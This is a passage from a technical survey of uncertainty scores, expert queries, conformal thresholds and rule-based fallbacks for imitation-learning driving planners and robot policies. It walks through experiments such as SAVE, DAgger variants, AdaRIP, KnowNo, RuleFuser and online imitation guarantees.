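A test on another traffic dataset, Argoverse, was less reassuring. De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data, then tried to detect them. They report AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79, but the results varied more between runs, and the unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones. They attribute this to unstable training after removing so much data. Such a reversal would be a serious problem in a car, because its monitor must be set in advance to treat either high or low scores as a sign of danger.

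### Warnings one second before a collision

De Vita and colleagues also tested whether the gradient predicts when a planner will fail. They used a simple driving simulator with three tasks: merging, crossing an intersection and driving through a roundabout. The planner had learned each task by reinforcement learning rather than imitation. They trained the detector on 10,000 drives without a collision and tested it on 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a crash. For the crashes, they used the score from one second before impact.

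| Method | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.999 | 0.643 | 0.851 |
| Isolation forest | 0.991 | 0.679 | 0.911 |
| Gradient of the past forecast | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.958 |

The autoencoder in the table learns to reconstruct the whole observed path, and the isolation forest flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. Every method did well on merging, but the new method did far better than the others at intersections. It took only 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute each score.

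These results are strong, but they show that crashes differ from safe driving shortly before impact. They don't test the planner on an unfamiliar road, since the roundabout was one of its training tasks. The one-second warning is also much shorter than the four seconds Filos and colleagues used in CARLA. Automatic brakes might still help, but a human would hardly have time to take over.

The balanced test set also makes false alarms look less important than they would be on the road. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.96 might catch 90% of crashes and raise a false alarm on 10% of safe drives. If one drive in 1,000 ended in a crash, that detector would produce 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones over 100,000 drives.

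### Disagreement between two robot policies

Uncertainty scores can also help researchers decide what to demonstrate to a robot next. Human demonstrations are expensive, and a vision-language-action model may already perform some tasks well and fail completely at others. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) used velocity-field disagreement (VFD) to find the tasks where new demonstrations would help most.

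VFD compares two copies of a flow model. One copy generates a sequence of actions from random noise. At every step, the researchers also compute the velocity that the other copy would produce at the same point, and square the difference between the two velocities. They then swap the copies and average the results. Each squared difference is weighted by s/(1 − s), where s is the progress from pure noise (0) to finished actions (1), so late steps count most. If the velocities differed by the same amount at each of ten steps, the last step would contribute almost half of the score.

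This weighting comes from a theorem. Römer and colleagues proved that, for the kind of flow model they use,

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫ s/(1 − s) × E‖v₁ − v₂‖² ds

Here p₁ and p₂ are the copies' distributions over action sequences, v₁ and v₂ are their velocities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E is an average over the first copy's partly finished sequences, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The score measures how far the distributions differ, so two copies that both allow a left and a right turn in the same proportions get a score near zero. In the entropy formula given earlier, the epistemic part is the members' average divergence from their average prediction. The average divergence between pairs of members is never smaller than this, so VFD gives an approximate upper limit on the epistemic part. The limit covers only disagreement between the copies, so a mistake they share adds nothing to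 it.

Training several such models from scratch would cost too much, so Römer and colleagues started from one pretrained model and trained each copy further on the same data in a different order. The copies may therefore share mistakes. Even so, in LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks for a robot arm, tasks with higher VFD scores had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.71. Ensembles of more than two copies were hardly better.

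### Choosing demonstrations with SAVE

SAVE, the procedure that Römer and colleagues built on this score, repeats five steps:

1. Compute the uncertainty of many possible starting situations for every task, without moving the robot.
2. Average the scores within each task.
3. Draw tasks at random, with a probability proportional to the average score raised to a power τ. If τ = 2, a task with twice the uncertainty is four times as likely to come up.
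4. In each drawn task, ask an expert for a demonstration from the most uncertain starting situation.
5. Continue training both copies on an equal mix of old and new demonstrations.

The random draw keeps a few odd situations from taking up the whole budget. The researchers tested the procedure with SmolVLA, a fairly small vision-language-action model, on the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10. Before the test, the model had learned 30 other tasks and three of the ten. It then received five demonstrations per round for 15 rounds. The table shows the average number of rounds it took to reach each success rate:

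| Success rate | Random choice | Most varied images | SAVE with generative uncertainty | SAVE with VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 60% | not reached | not reached | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Final success rate | 54.6% | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.1% |

Generative uncertainty, the closest competitor, measures the spread of finished actions when both copies start from the same noise. Römer and colleagues report that VFD needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the other uncertainty scores in SAVE, 50% fewer than random choice, and 45% fewer than choice by visual variety. VFD had no advantage in reaching 40%. Most of the eventual gain came from choosing the right tasks, and choosing the starting situation within a task added little.

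The same score was less impressive as an alarm during execution, where it caught 79% of failures with an accuracy of 67%. If accuracy here means the share of correct verdicts, and the robot succeeded about as often as in its final evaluation, the score also raised false alarms in roughly four out of ten successful attempts. On the same assumptions, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been just as accurate.

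### The same task with a single policy

In October 2026, Keller, Bloße and colleagues asked in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* whether the second copy was necessary. They applied the variance formula of a Gaussian process to the internal features of one trained SmolVLA model. The result, which they call kernel variance, is low if the demonstrations contain similar situations and high if they do not. It requires no further training of the robot model.

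They tried two versions. One uses features from the part of the model that processes images and language, and the other uses features from the part that generates actions. Both matched VFD in ranking the LIBERO-10 tasks by difficulty, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75, compared with 0.75 for VFD. (The sign is reversed here, so higher is better.) The researchers then repeated the SAVE experiment with each score:

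| Score | Final success rate | New demonstrations out of 75 requests | Extra GPU minutes per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.7% | 46 | none |
| VFD | 61.9% | 69 | 43.8 |
| Generative uncertainty | 64.4% | 63 | 44.6 |
| Kernel variance, image and language features | 65.7% | 75 | 1.0 |
| Kernel variance, action features | 61.8% | 75 | 12.0 |

With only three runs per method, the differences between the uncertainty scores are too small to rank them. VFD also fell short of the 67.1% that Römer and colleagues had reported. The difference in GPU time is much clearer. Scoring 500 starting situations took 38.8 minutes with VFD and 0.8 minutes with the kernel version, which is almost 50 times faster. Most of VFD's extra time per round went to training the second copy.

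The column of new demonstrations gives some reason to doubt the comparison with random choice. SAVE's rules allow requests for demonstrations that the model already has. Random choice often wasted requests this way, so VFD supplied 1.5 times as many new demonstrations. Part of VFD's advantage must come from having more data, not from choosing it better. Keller and colleagues kept the original rules and code, so the earlier paper's 50% saving over random choice probably has the same weakness.

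### What the robot benchmark measures

Keller and colleagues also compared the uncertainty scores with a simple count of how many demonstrations of each task the model had seen. This count had a correlation of 0.82 with success, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. At the start of the experiment, a score could do well just by separating the three tasks the model had seen from the seven it had not, because the model succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at the three and almost always failed at the others.

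Recognising gaps in the demonstrations is still useful, because a robot in a new kitchen has no list of task labels to count. But the benchmark provides little evidence about the harder question of which attempts at the *same* task will fail. After ten rounds of random choice, about 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated attempts from the same starting situation, and only 20–25% came from lasting differences between starting situations within a task. If the robot succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next from an identical start, a score computed before it moves cannot predict both outcomes.

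Within tasks, the best kernel version predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for VFD. The two methods also picked out different situations. The rank correlation between VFD and the kernel version that needs less compute was 0.59 across all tasks but only about 0.26 within individual tasks. The outcomes were too noisy to show which method's choices were better.

The researchers created clearer differences by changing the camera images, the instructions, the scene or the robot's position. Kernel variance detected most of these changes at least as well as VFD. Separate detectors attached to the cameras, the instruction and the robot's state also showed which input was unfamiliar. The version that needed less computation missed one change completely. When the robot reported its hand as 3 centimetres away from its true position, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, although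 a detector attached directly to the robot's state caught every case. The larger model's features had presumably lost the difference, as in the feature collapse described in the previous section.

### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

A score that detects unfamiliar inputs will raise unnecessary alarms if the policy can cope with them. In the tests by Keller and colleagues, the robot succeeded in 79% of attempts under normal conditions. Blacking out its wrist camera reduced this to zero, and replacing the names of objects with synonyms reduced it to 27%. Kernel variance detected both changes almost perfectly. But it was just as good at detecting some changes that lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered the rate by about 40 points. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score without reducing the success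 rate.

Across all the changes, the ones that were easier to detect tended to do more harm, with a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79. The correlation depends on which changes the researchers tested, and it would have been weaker if they had included more harmless novelties, such as an unusual tablecloth.

Other signs of failure do not depend on unfamiliarity. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour from one moment to the next and for a lack of progress on the task, without needing examples of failure. The two signs complement each other. For example, the robot arm studied by He and colleagues, which smoothly replayed an old movement after the cup had gone, might look consistent but would make no progress towards grasping it.

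### From a warning to a better plan

SAVE improved later behaviour by supplying new demonstrations, and the collision detector only monitored the planner. None of these experiments used a score to choose the robot's or the car's next movement from several candidates, whereas the CARLA experiments with RIP directly tested the choice of plan.

Some of these scores could not be used to choose between plans even in principle. Kernel variance and the gradient score on *Shifts* depend only on the observed situation, so they are the same for every plan the robot might follow there. VFD, as Römer and colleagues define it, averages over several generated action sequences and also returns one number per situation. These scores can indicate that a robot should stop or ask for help, but not whether it should reach to the left or right of an obstacle.

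A planner needs a score for each candidate, as RIP has. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) partly meets this need for flow models, with a score that can differ between action sequences in the same situation. The score depends on whether the velocities around a partly generated sequence push nearby sequences together or apart. The method uses it to decide how many actions the robot carries out before planning again. However, the score estimates the total spread that one network predicts, which does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

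## Handing control to a human or to fixed rules

When every available plan is bad, choosing carefully among them helps little. The system can instead pass the decision to a human, or to a program that follows fixed traffic rules. This requires a way to decide when to hand over control, and whoever takes over has to be ready in time.

### Collecting advice where the imitator goes wrong

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets its demonstrations from the situations an imitator actually reaches. Ross and colleagues describe a simple loop:

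1. Record the expert and train an imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new imitator on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

In early rounds the expert can make some of the driving decisions, so that a poor imitator doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never meet. At the end, the designers keep the imitator that does best in validation.

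With enough rounds and enough data per round, at least one of the imitators achieves the linear bound given earlier, J(expert) + uTε, plus a constant. The term ε is the error of the best single policy on all the data collected, including situations the imitators reached through their own mistakes. The bound is therefore useful only if a single policy can fit all of those situations.

In a test with the video game Super Mario Bros., an imitator trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's imitators also got stuck at first, but the expert then supplied the actions needed to escape, and DAgger added them to the training data.

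DAgger takes a lot of labeling because an expert must choose an action for every situation the imitator visits. Human labels may also be poor, since people steer badly when the car does not respond to their steering. Letting a half-trained imitator drive on a real road is dangerous.

### Asking only when necessary

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which reduced the number of queries to the expert. A second network predicts whether the imitator's steering would differ too much from the expert's. If so, the expert drives, and the method adds only these situations to the training data. The limit was a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, and about 22% of the initial training examples exceeded it.

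The tests used a racing simulator and three tracks that were not in the training data. Even the first imitator drove perfectly with the second network deciding when to hand control to the expert. The expert had control 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of training, the imitator no longer needed help.

The expert in this test was a program with access to the simulator's exact state, so it could take over instantly. The second network receives the imitator's internal features as input, so feature collapse can make both networks treat the same new scene as familiar. Zhang and Cho expect the second network to handle new situations better because its task is simpler and it trains on separate examples, but its output in an unfamiliar scene is still an extrapolation.

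Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used disagreement within an ensemble instead. The imitator may act only if it meets two conditions:

- The variance of the members' proposed actions is below a threshold χ. Menda and colleagues call this the doubt rule.
- The squared difference between the members' average action and the expert's action is below a threshold τ. This is the discrepancy rule.

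In a test on a pendulum that the imitator had to bring to rest, the discrepancy rule alone let the imitator act in scattered states where its output matched the expert's by chance, and many of these states were dangerous. The doubt rule kept it close to states the expert had demonstrated. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule also produced better imitators for the same loss of performance during training.

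The combined rule does not save the expert any work, because the expert must supply an action at every step, either for comparison or to carry out. But *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that an expert who is already supplying actions can take over without delay. The doubt rule alone would leave the expert free while the members agree, but the expert would have to respond to a sudden request when they disagree.

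Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats familiar situations as safe. A robot that feeds people may have moved a spoon towards a mouth thousands of times, yet a small error there is still harmful. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) therefore designed *ThriftyDAgger* so that the robot asks for help when a situation is novel or risky. They measure novelty by the ensemble's variance, and risk as one minus an estimated probability of completing the task, discounted so that later success counts for less. The risk estimate also comes from a learned model, so they rely on it only in familiar situations.

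They also count the cost of interrupting people. If a supervisor takes over C times, each time for I steps, and switching costs L steps, the total burden is

B = C × (L + I)

Suppose each intervention adds 20 steps of burden for switching. Ten interventions of 5 steps then have a burden of 250, while two interventions of 25 steps have a burden of 90, although the human performs 50 actions in both cases. ThriftyDAgger therefore makes it harder to hand control back to the robot than to leave it with the human. The robot resumes only when its risk is below the median of past situations and its proposed action is close to the human's.

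Robots that used ThriftyDAgger to determine when to request human help completed every trial of a simulated task and a physical cable-routing task. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on the concentration task by 58%.

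### AdaRIP, step by step

Filos and colleagues added queries to robust imitative planning and called the result AdaRIP, for adaptive robust imitative planning. SAVE, described in the previous section, requests demonstrations between rounds of training, but AdaRIP requests them while the car is driving. It starts with the same ensemble of imitative models and repeats the following steps:

1. Observe the scene x and find the plan y* with the best combined score.
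2. Compute u(y*), the variance of the models' log-densities for that plan.
3. If u(y*) is above a threshold τ, ask the expert what to do in x, and replace y* with the expert's plan.
4. Store the scene and the expert's plan in a buffer B.
5. Update the models on B.
6. Pass the plan to the controller, move the car, and observe the next scene.

If the variance is below τ, the car skips steps 3 to 5 and follows its own plan. If τ = 10 and three models give the chosen plan log-densities of −20, −28 and −40, the variance is about 68, so the car requests help. The safe plan in the earlier three-model example had a variance of 0.2, so the car would follow that plan.

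The new demonstrations come from the scenes in which the models disagreed. Filos and colleagues tested AdaRIP on the CARNOVEL tasks where the original method had done worst, and the success rate rose as the car collected more demonstrations. The expert was again CARLA's autopilot, which responds immediately.

Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that AdaRIP is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The algorithm makes this likely because it updates the models on the buffer B, which contains only recent queries, whereas DAgger trains on all the data collected so far. A car that has just learned about roundabouts from B might therefore get worse at ordinary junctions. They add that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations, and they leave both problems to future work.

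The claim that AdaRIP can adapt to any distribution shift is too strong. The car learns about a new scene only if the models disagree about the chosen plan. If they all give a high score to driving across the island, the car doesn't request a demonstration and will make the same mistake next time.

### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold produces needless queries, while a high one misses failures. Suppose that engineers record the variance in 1,000 stretches of driving, 20 of which would end in a crash without help. The numbers in this table are made up:

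| Threshold τ | Crashes missed, out of 20 | Needless queries, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 300 |
| 20 | 4 | 100 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed crash is than a needless query. If it is 50 times as bad, the total harm, measured in needless queries, is 350, 300 and 520 for the low, middle and high thresholds, so the middle one is best. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the lowest threshold is best by a wide margin. But at that threshold only 19 of the car's 319 queries prevent a crash, and a supervisor who sees so many false alarms may stop paying attention.

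Filos and colleagues set τ on validation data to keep the share of missed failures at a chosen level. This requires examples of failure, which are scarce for a good driver. In the made-up data, the lowest threshold misses 5% of crashes, but that is only one crash out of 20. If the true share were 20%, a sample of 20 would still contain at most one miss about 7% of the time.

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from a budget for requests to the supervisor, so it doesn't need examples of failure. If the supervisor is willing to answer requests in 1% of time steps, the method sets each threshold at the level that 1% of past situations exceeded. Because either novelty or risk can trigger a request, the two thresholds together would have flagged between 1% and 2% of those situations. This is easy to use, but it controls the number of requests, not the number of failures. In a new city, almost every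 scene might exceed the novelty threshold, and requests would then exceed the budget.

As AdaRIP updates its models from its queries, the variance changes for familiar scenes as well as new ones. A threshold that missed 5% of failures before the update may miss a different share afterwards, so engineers would need to set it again.

### Conformal prediction for robots that ask

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

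The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability, which may be badly calibrated. To correct for this, Ren and colleagues use a calibration set of past cases for which they know the right option:

1. In each calibration case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
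2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With N cases and an allowed failure rate ε, take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q.
3. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a human to choose.

With 99 calibration cases and ε = 0.15, q is the 85th lowest score. Suppose q is 0.7. The robot then keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 80% and 10%, the robot takes the plastic bowl.

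The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has an 85% chance of being among the lowest 85, in which case the robot keeps the right option. If humans always choose correctly, the robot completes at least 85% of its tasks on average. This holds even with a poor language model, which raises q, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

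This average is over both the choice of calibration set and the new cases. Ren and colleagues also give a version for one fixed calibration set. It uses 400 calibration cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the set has a 99% probability of giving at least the promised success rate. For tasks with several steps, they score a whole sequence by the lowest confidence the model gives to a correct step, because the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives.

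The guarantee concerns the average over all cases, so a system can meet it while failing often in a rare kind of case. If roundabouts made up 10% of cases, a system could fail at every one and still succeed 85% of the time overall by succeeding in about 94% of the others. The guarantee also covers task completion, not harm. A robot fails safely if it halts because none of its remaining options is right, but it will carry out a wrong option if that is the only one left.

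Most importantly for a planner, the argument about ranks fails if the new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose that in an unfamiliar kitchen the model assigns the right option a probability below 30% half the time. The threshold would then remove the right option in those cases, and the success rate would be about 50%, regardless of the calibration target. A threshold calibrated in Town01 therefore provides no guarantee at roundabouts. Engineers could add roundabouts to the calibration set, but only if they realised the car would meet them.

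### Acting, asking or learning

A human's answer helps only if the robot can carry it out. KnowNo assumes that it can, but a robot may know that a block belongs in the left-hand hole and still be unable to insert it. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) treat knowing what to do and being able to do it as separate problems.

Their robot generates ten possible action sequences with a diffusion policy. A second model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and judges which of them match the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. Conformal prediction then determines which options to keep:

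- If one action remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks a question, such as which hole the user meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a human to take over, and learns corrections to its policy from the demonstration.

Answering a question takes the user much less effort than taking over. Disagreement between action models cannot distinguish situations that call for a question from those that call for a takeover, and it may lead to a takeover when there are several good ways to grasp a cup. The table shows the average share of time steps in which a human had to intervene, counting each question as one step. In HG-DAgger, a human watches the robot and decides when to step in.

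| Method | Placing a cup | Inserting a block | Simulated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
| HG-DAgger | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 16% | 26% | 27% |

The reduction is large compared with EnsembleDAgger, but small compared with HG-DAgger on the block task. HG-DAgger's figure leaves out the time the human spends watching.

Calibration also made the robot less likely to act on a misunderstanding. When instructions for the cup task were ambiguous, an earlier method that used an uncalibrated vision-language model took a wrong action in 40% of trials. With calibration and questions, the robot took a wrong action in 10% of trials, succeeded in 65%, and rightly asked for help in the other 25%.

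Training on the human's corrections then raised the success rate to 80%, but wrong actions also rose, from two to four in 20 trials, and the robot no longer asked for a takeover. The increase in wrong actions may be due to chance, but a robot that learns more may also stop asking for help too soon. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after training because the policy has changed, and they take half of the action samples from the original policy to limit forgetting.

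The target success rate was 85%, and the test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the tests satisfy the main condition of the guarantee by design. The method also assumes that the predicted outcomes are correct. On the block and simulated tasks, where precise contact is hard to predict, the success rate fell short of the target.

### Falling back on traffic rules

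A program of fixed rules can take over immediately, at any hour. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) combines such a program with a learned planner and shifts the balance between them gradually, without a threshold.

Both planners rate the same candidate paths. The rule planner scores each path against seven rules in order of importance, starting with avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. RuleFuser converts these scores into probabilities and multiplies them by a constant, N_prior, so the rules carry as much weight as that many examples. The learned planner adds its own evidence count for each path, which is high if the training data contain similar scenes and paths. The car takes the path with the highest total.

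Suppose that N_prior is 100 and there are three paths:

| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule planner | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Learned planner, familiar scene | 50 | 900 | 50 |
| Total, familiar scene | 120 | 920 | 60 |
| Learned planner, unfamiliar scene | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Total, unfamiliar scene | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The learned planner prefers path B by the same proportion in both scenes. The car takes path B in the familiar scene, where the planner's evidence outweighs the rules, but takes path A in the unfamiliar scene, where it does not.

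Patrikar and colleagues trained the learned planner on recorded driving in Boston or Singapore and tested it in the other city. Cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds, and the percentages of plans that hit another vehicle or left the road. The safety score combines these two kinds of failure, and lower is better.

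| Test | Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Off the road | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | Learned | 0.76 m | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.55 |
| | Rules | 1.08 m | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.25 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.96 m | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.23 |
| Trained in Singapore, tested in Boston | Learned | 0.57 m | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.75 |
| | Rules | 1.04 m | 1.12% | 0.03% | 0.76 |
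| | RuleFuser | 0.85 m | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.61 |

RuleFuser's safety score was 58% better than the learned planner's in Singapore and 19% better in Boston, an average of 38%. In Singapore, the rule planner did almost as well alone, so nearly all the gain came from the rules. The Boston result is better evidence for combining the planners, because RuleFuser was clearly safer there than either planner alone. The rule planner assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed, which led to rear-end collisions, while the learned planner left the road more often.

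The distance from the human path grew by 26% in Singapore and 49% in Boston, though the abstract describes the loss in imitation as small. In the cities where the learned planner was trained, the distance grew by 71% and 82%, although the rules should matter least there. Some of this deviation may be harmless, since a car can drive safely without copying a particular human.

The evidence counts indicate how closely the new city resembled the training data. Average total evidence fell by two thirds when the planner trained in Boston was tested in Singapore, but by only a fifth when the planner trained in Singapore was tested in Boston. The smaller drop may be reasonable, because driving straight along a lane is much the same in both cities. But the counts come from a density model fitted to learned features, so they could also miss a real difference. RuleFuser still balanced safety and imitation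 better than mixing the planners in fixed proportions, so the counts added useful information.

All of these results come from comparing plans with recorded traffic, in which other drivers cannot react. Patrikar and colleagues did not run tests in which the car carries out its plans, and left those for future work.

### Two events at Waymo

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Some of the cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff before going on. These requests arrived together, and the backlog left some cars stopped in the streets.

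Even a service that normally has staff to spare can be overloaded. Suppose ten people each answer two requests a minute for a fleet of 1,000 cars, and each car asks once every 100 minutes. The staff can answer 20 requests a minute and receive only 10. If 300 cars then reach dark traffic signals in the same minute, the last one waits about a quarter of an hour, even though each request may be sensible. A budget based on the average number of queries does not protect against this, because the event that makes one car uncertain makes many others uncertain at once.

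A fixed rule can reduce the number of requests waiting for a human, if a suitable rule exists. California law, for example, requires drivers to treat a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop. But a car that follows this rule without asking a human must still judge whether other drivers are following it.

In autumn 2026, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem, continuing into closed freeway lanes when they should have stopped or changed course. This led to a California freeway ban and a recall. More staff would not have helped, because the cars never requested assistance.

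Neither event tests the argument about imitation and epistemic uncertainty. Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars drive by imitation alone, and the company's published research combines imitation with rewards and penalties. At the closed lanes, the cars' uncertainty may have been low, or it may have been high but still below the threshold for asking for help. The fault may also have been in another part of the system, such as the map or the software that detects traffic cones. Records of the cars' uncertainty before they entered the lanes could help distinguish these explanations, but those records are not public.

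## Guarantees for imitators that ask when their hypotheses disagree

The conformal guarantee in the previous section fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. Another line of theory assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses about the expert is correct, and lets the learner ask for help when its hypotheses disagree. This approach needs no assumption about which situations will come up.

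AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, want such a learner because an agent that always acts as a trusted human would is as safe as that human, and nobody has to list everything it must avoid. An imperfect imitator can be less safe than the human in a novel situation. Jessica Taylor's wiki page *Reliable prediction* (2016) argues that most learning theory gives too weak a guarantee for such situations, because the new data may not resemble the training data and a single wrong prediction can be catastrophic.

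### Be accurate or abstain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a form of learning in which the learner can decline to answer. It receives inputs one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, it must either give an answer within ε of the truth or output "I don't know". If it abstains, it then observes the answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of abstentions must also be limited, since otherwise a learner could succeed by never answering.

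In the main example, an agent travels through a network of roads, and the cost of each road is an unknown weighted sum of three features. After one trip, the agent has seen that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Both the weights (1, 1, 1) and the true weights (1, 2, 0) fit these observations exactly. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit, so the agent can predict its cost. A road with features (0, 0, 1) costs 1 under the first set of weights and 0 under the true ones, so the agent must abstain. An agent that adopted (1, 1, 1) would estimate that the best route costs 14, when it actually costs 12, and would forever keep taking its usual route, which costs 13.

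If the list of hypotheses is finite and the observed answers contain no noise, the learner can predict whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it abstains, observes the correct answer and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. It deletes at least one hypothesis each time it abstains, so a learner with |H| hypotheses abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where one unknown patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner abstains at most 89 times before it can predict every evening's outcome. Memorising the outcome for each possible group of patrons separately could take 1,024 abstentions.

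However, a learner that never guesses can have to abstain very often. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if certain features, out of n, are all present. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must abstain when unsure may need to do so on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 features, that is 41 mistakes against about a million abstentions. Noise also increases the amount of data needed. To estimate the bias of a coin to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the method in the paper needs 738 tosses. According to Taylor's page, such guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of hypotheses or linear predictors.

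### An imitator that acts only on agreement

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applied the idea to a human whose choices are partly random, in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed repeated episodes, so a driver who crashed, for example, would start the next episode with a new car.

Each hypothesis is a complete policy, which gives a probability to every action after any history. At each step, the imitator does the following:

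1. Multiply each hypothesis's prior weight by the probabilities it gave to the human's past choices, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The imitator's own choices do not count as evidence.
2. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it.
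4. Draw an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability θ, ask the human to choose.

Suppose that four hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and that α = 0.1. The imitator keeps the hypothesis with weight 0.3, which is a third of the running total of 0.9. It drops the one with weight 0.09, which is only 9.1% of the running total of 0.99, and also the last one. It now has to choose between two actions:

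| | Left | Right | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If hypothesis 2 is true, the car turns left with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, which is 1.3 times the human's 0.6. In general, as long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the human to take any given action, so an action the human would never take has probability zero, no matter how many other hypotheses assign it positive probability.

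The leftover probability depends only on disagreement, so two hypotheses that both give left and right 50% each never cause a query.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. The agent makes four yes-or-no choices for each recommendation, with probabilities that differ between clients, and there are 531,441 hypotheses about these probabilities. A client quits if the recommendations clearly come from the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, or in about 4% of the steps with a client to serve, and no client quit.

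### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and |A| the number of possible actions. All but one of the bounds contain the quantity

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The paper proves five main results:

- **Limited querying.** The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most s.
- **Top models contain truth.** The probability that the imitator keeps the true hypothesis at every step is at least 1 − α/w.
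- **Predictive convergence.** At each step, add up the differences between the imitator's own action probabilities and the human's, and cube the total. If α < w and the imitator always keeps the true hypothesis, the expected sum of these cubes over all time is at most s / (1 − α/w).
- **KL bound.** On the same conditions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between events under the imitator and under the human, over t steps, is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).
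- **Preserving unlikeliness.** Let P be the probability that a bad event happens within t steps if the human always acts. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis is always kept is at most

t²s / [ log( t²s / (27P) ) − 3 log log( 1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3P^(1/3)) ) ]³

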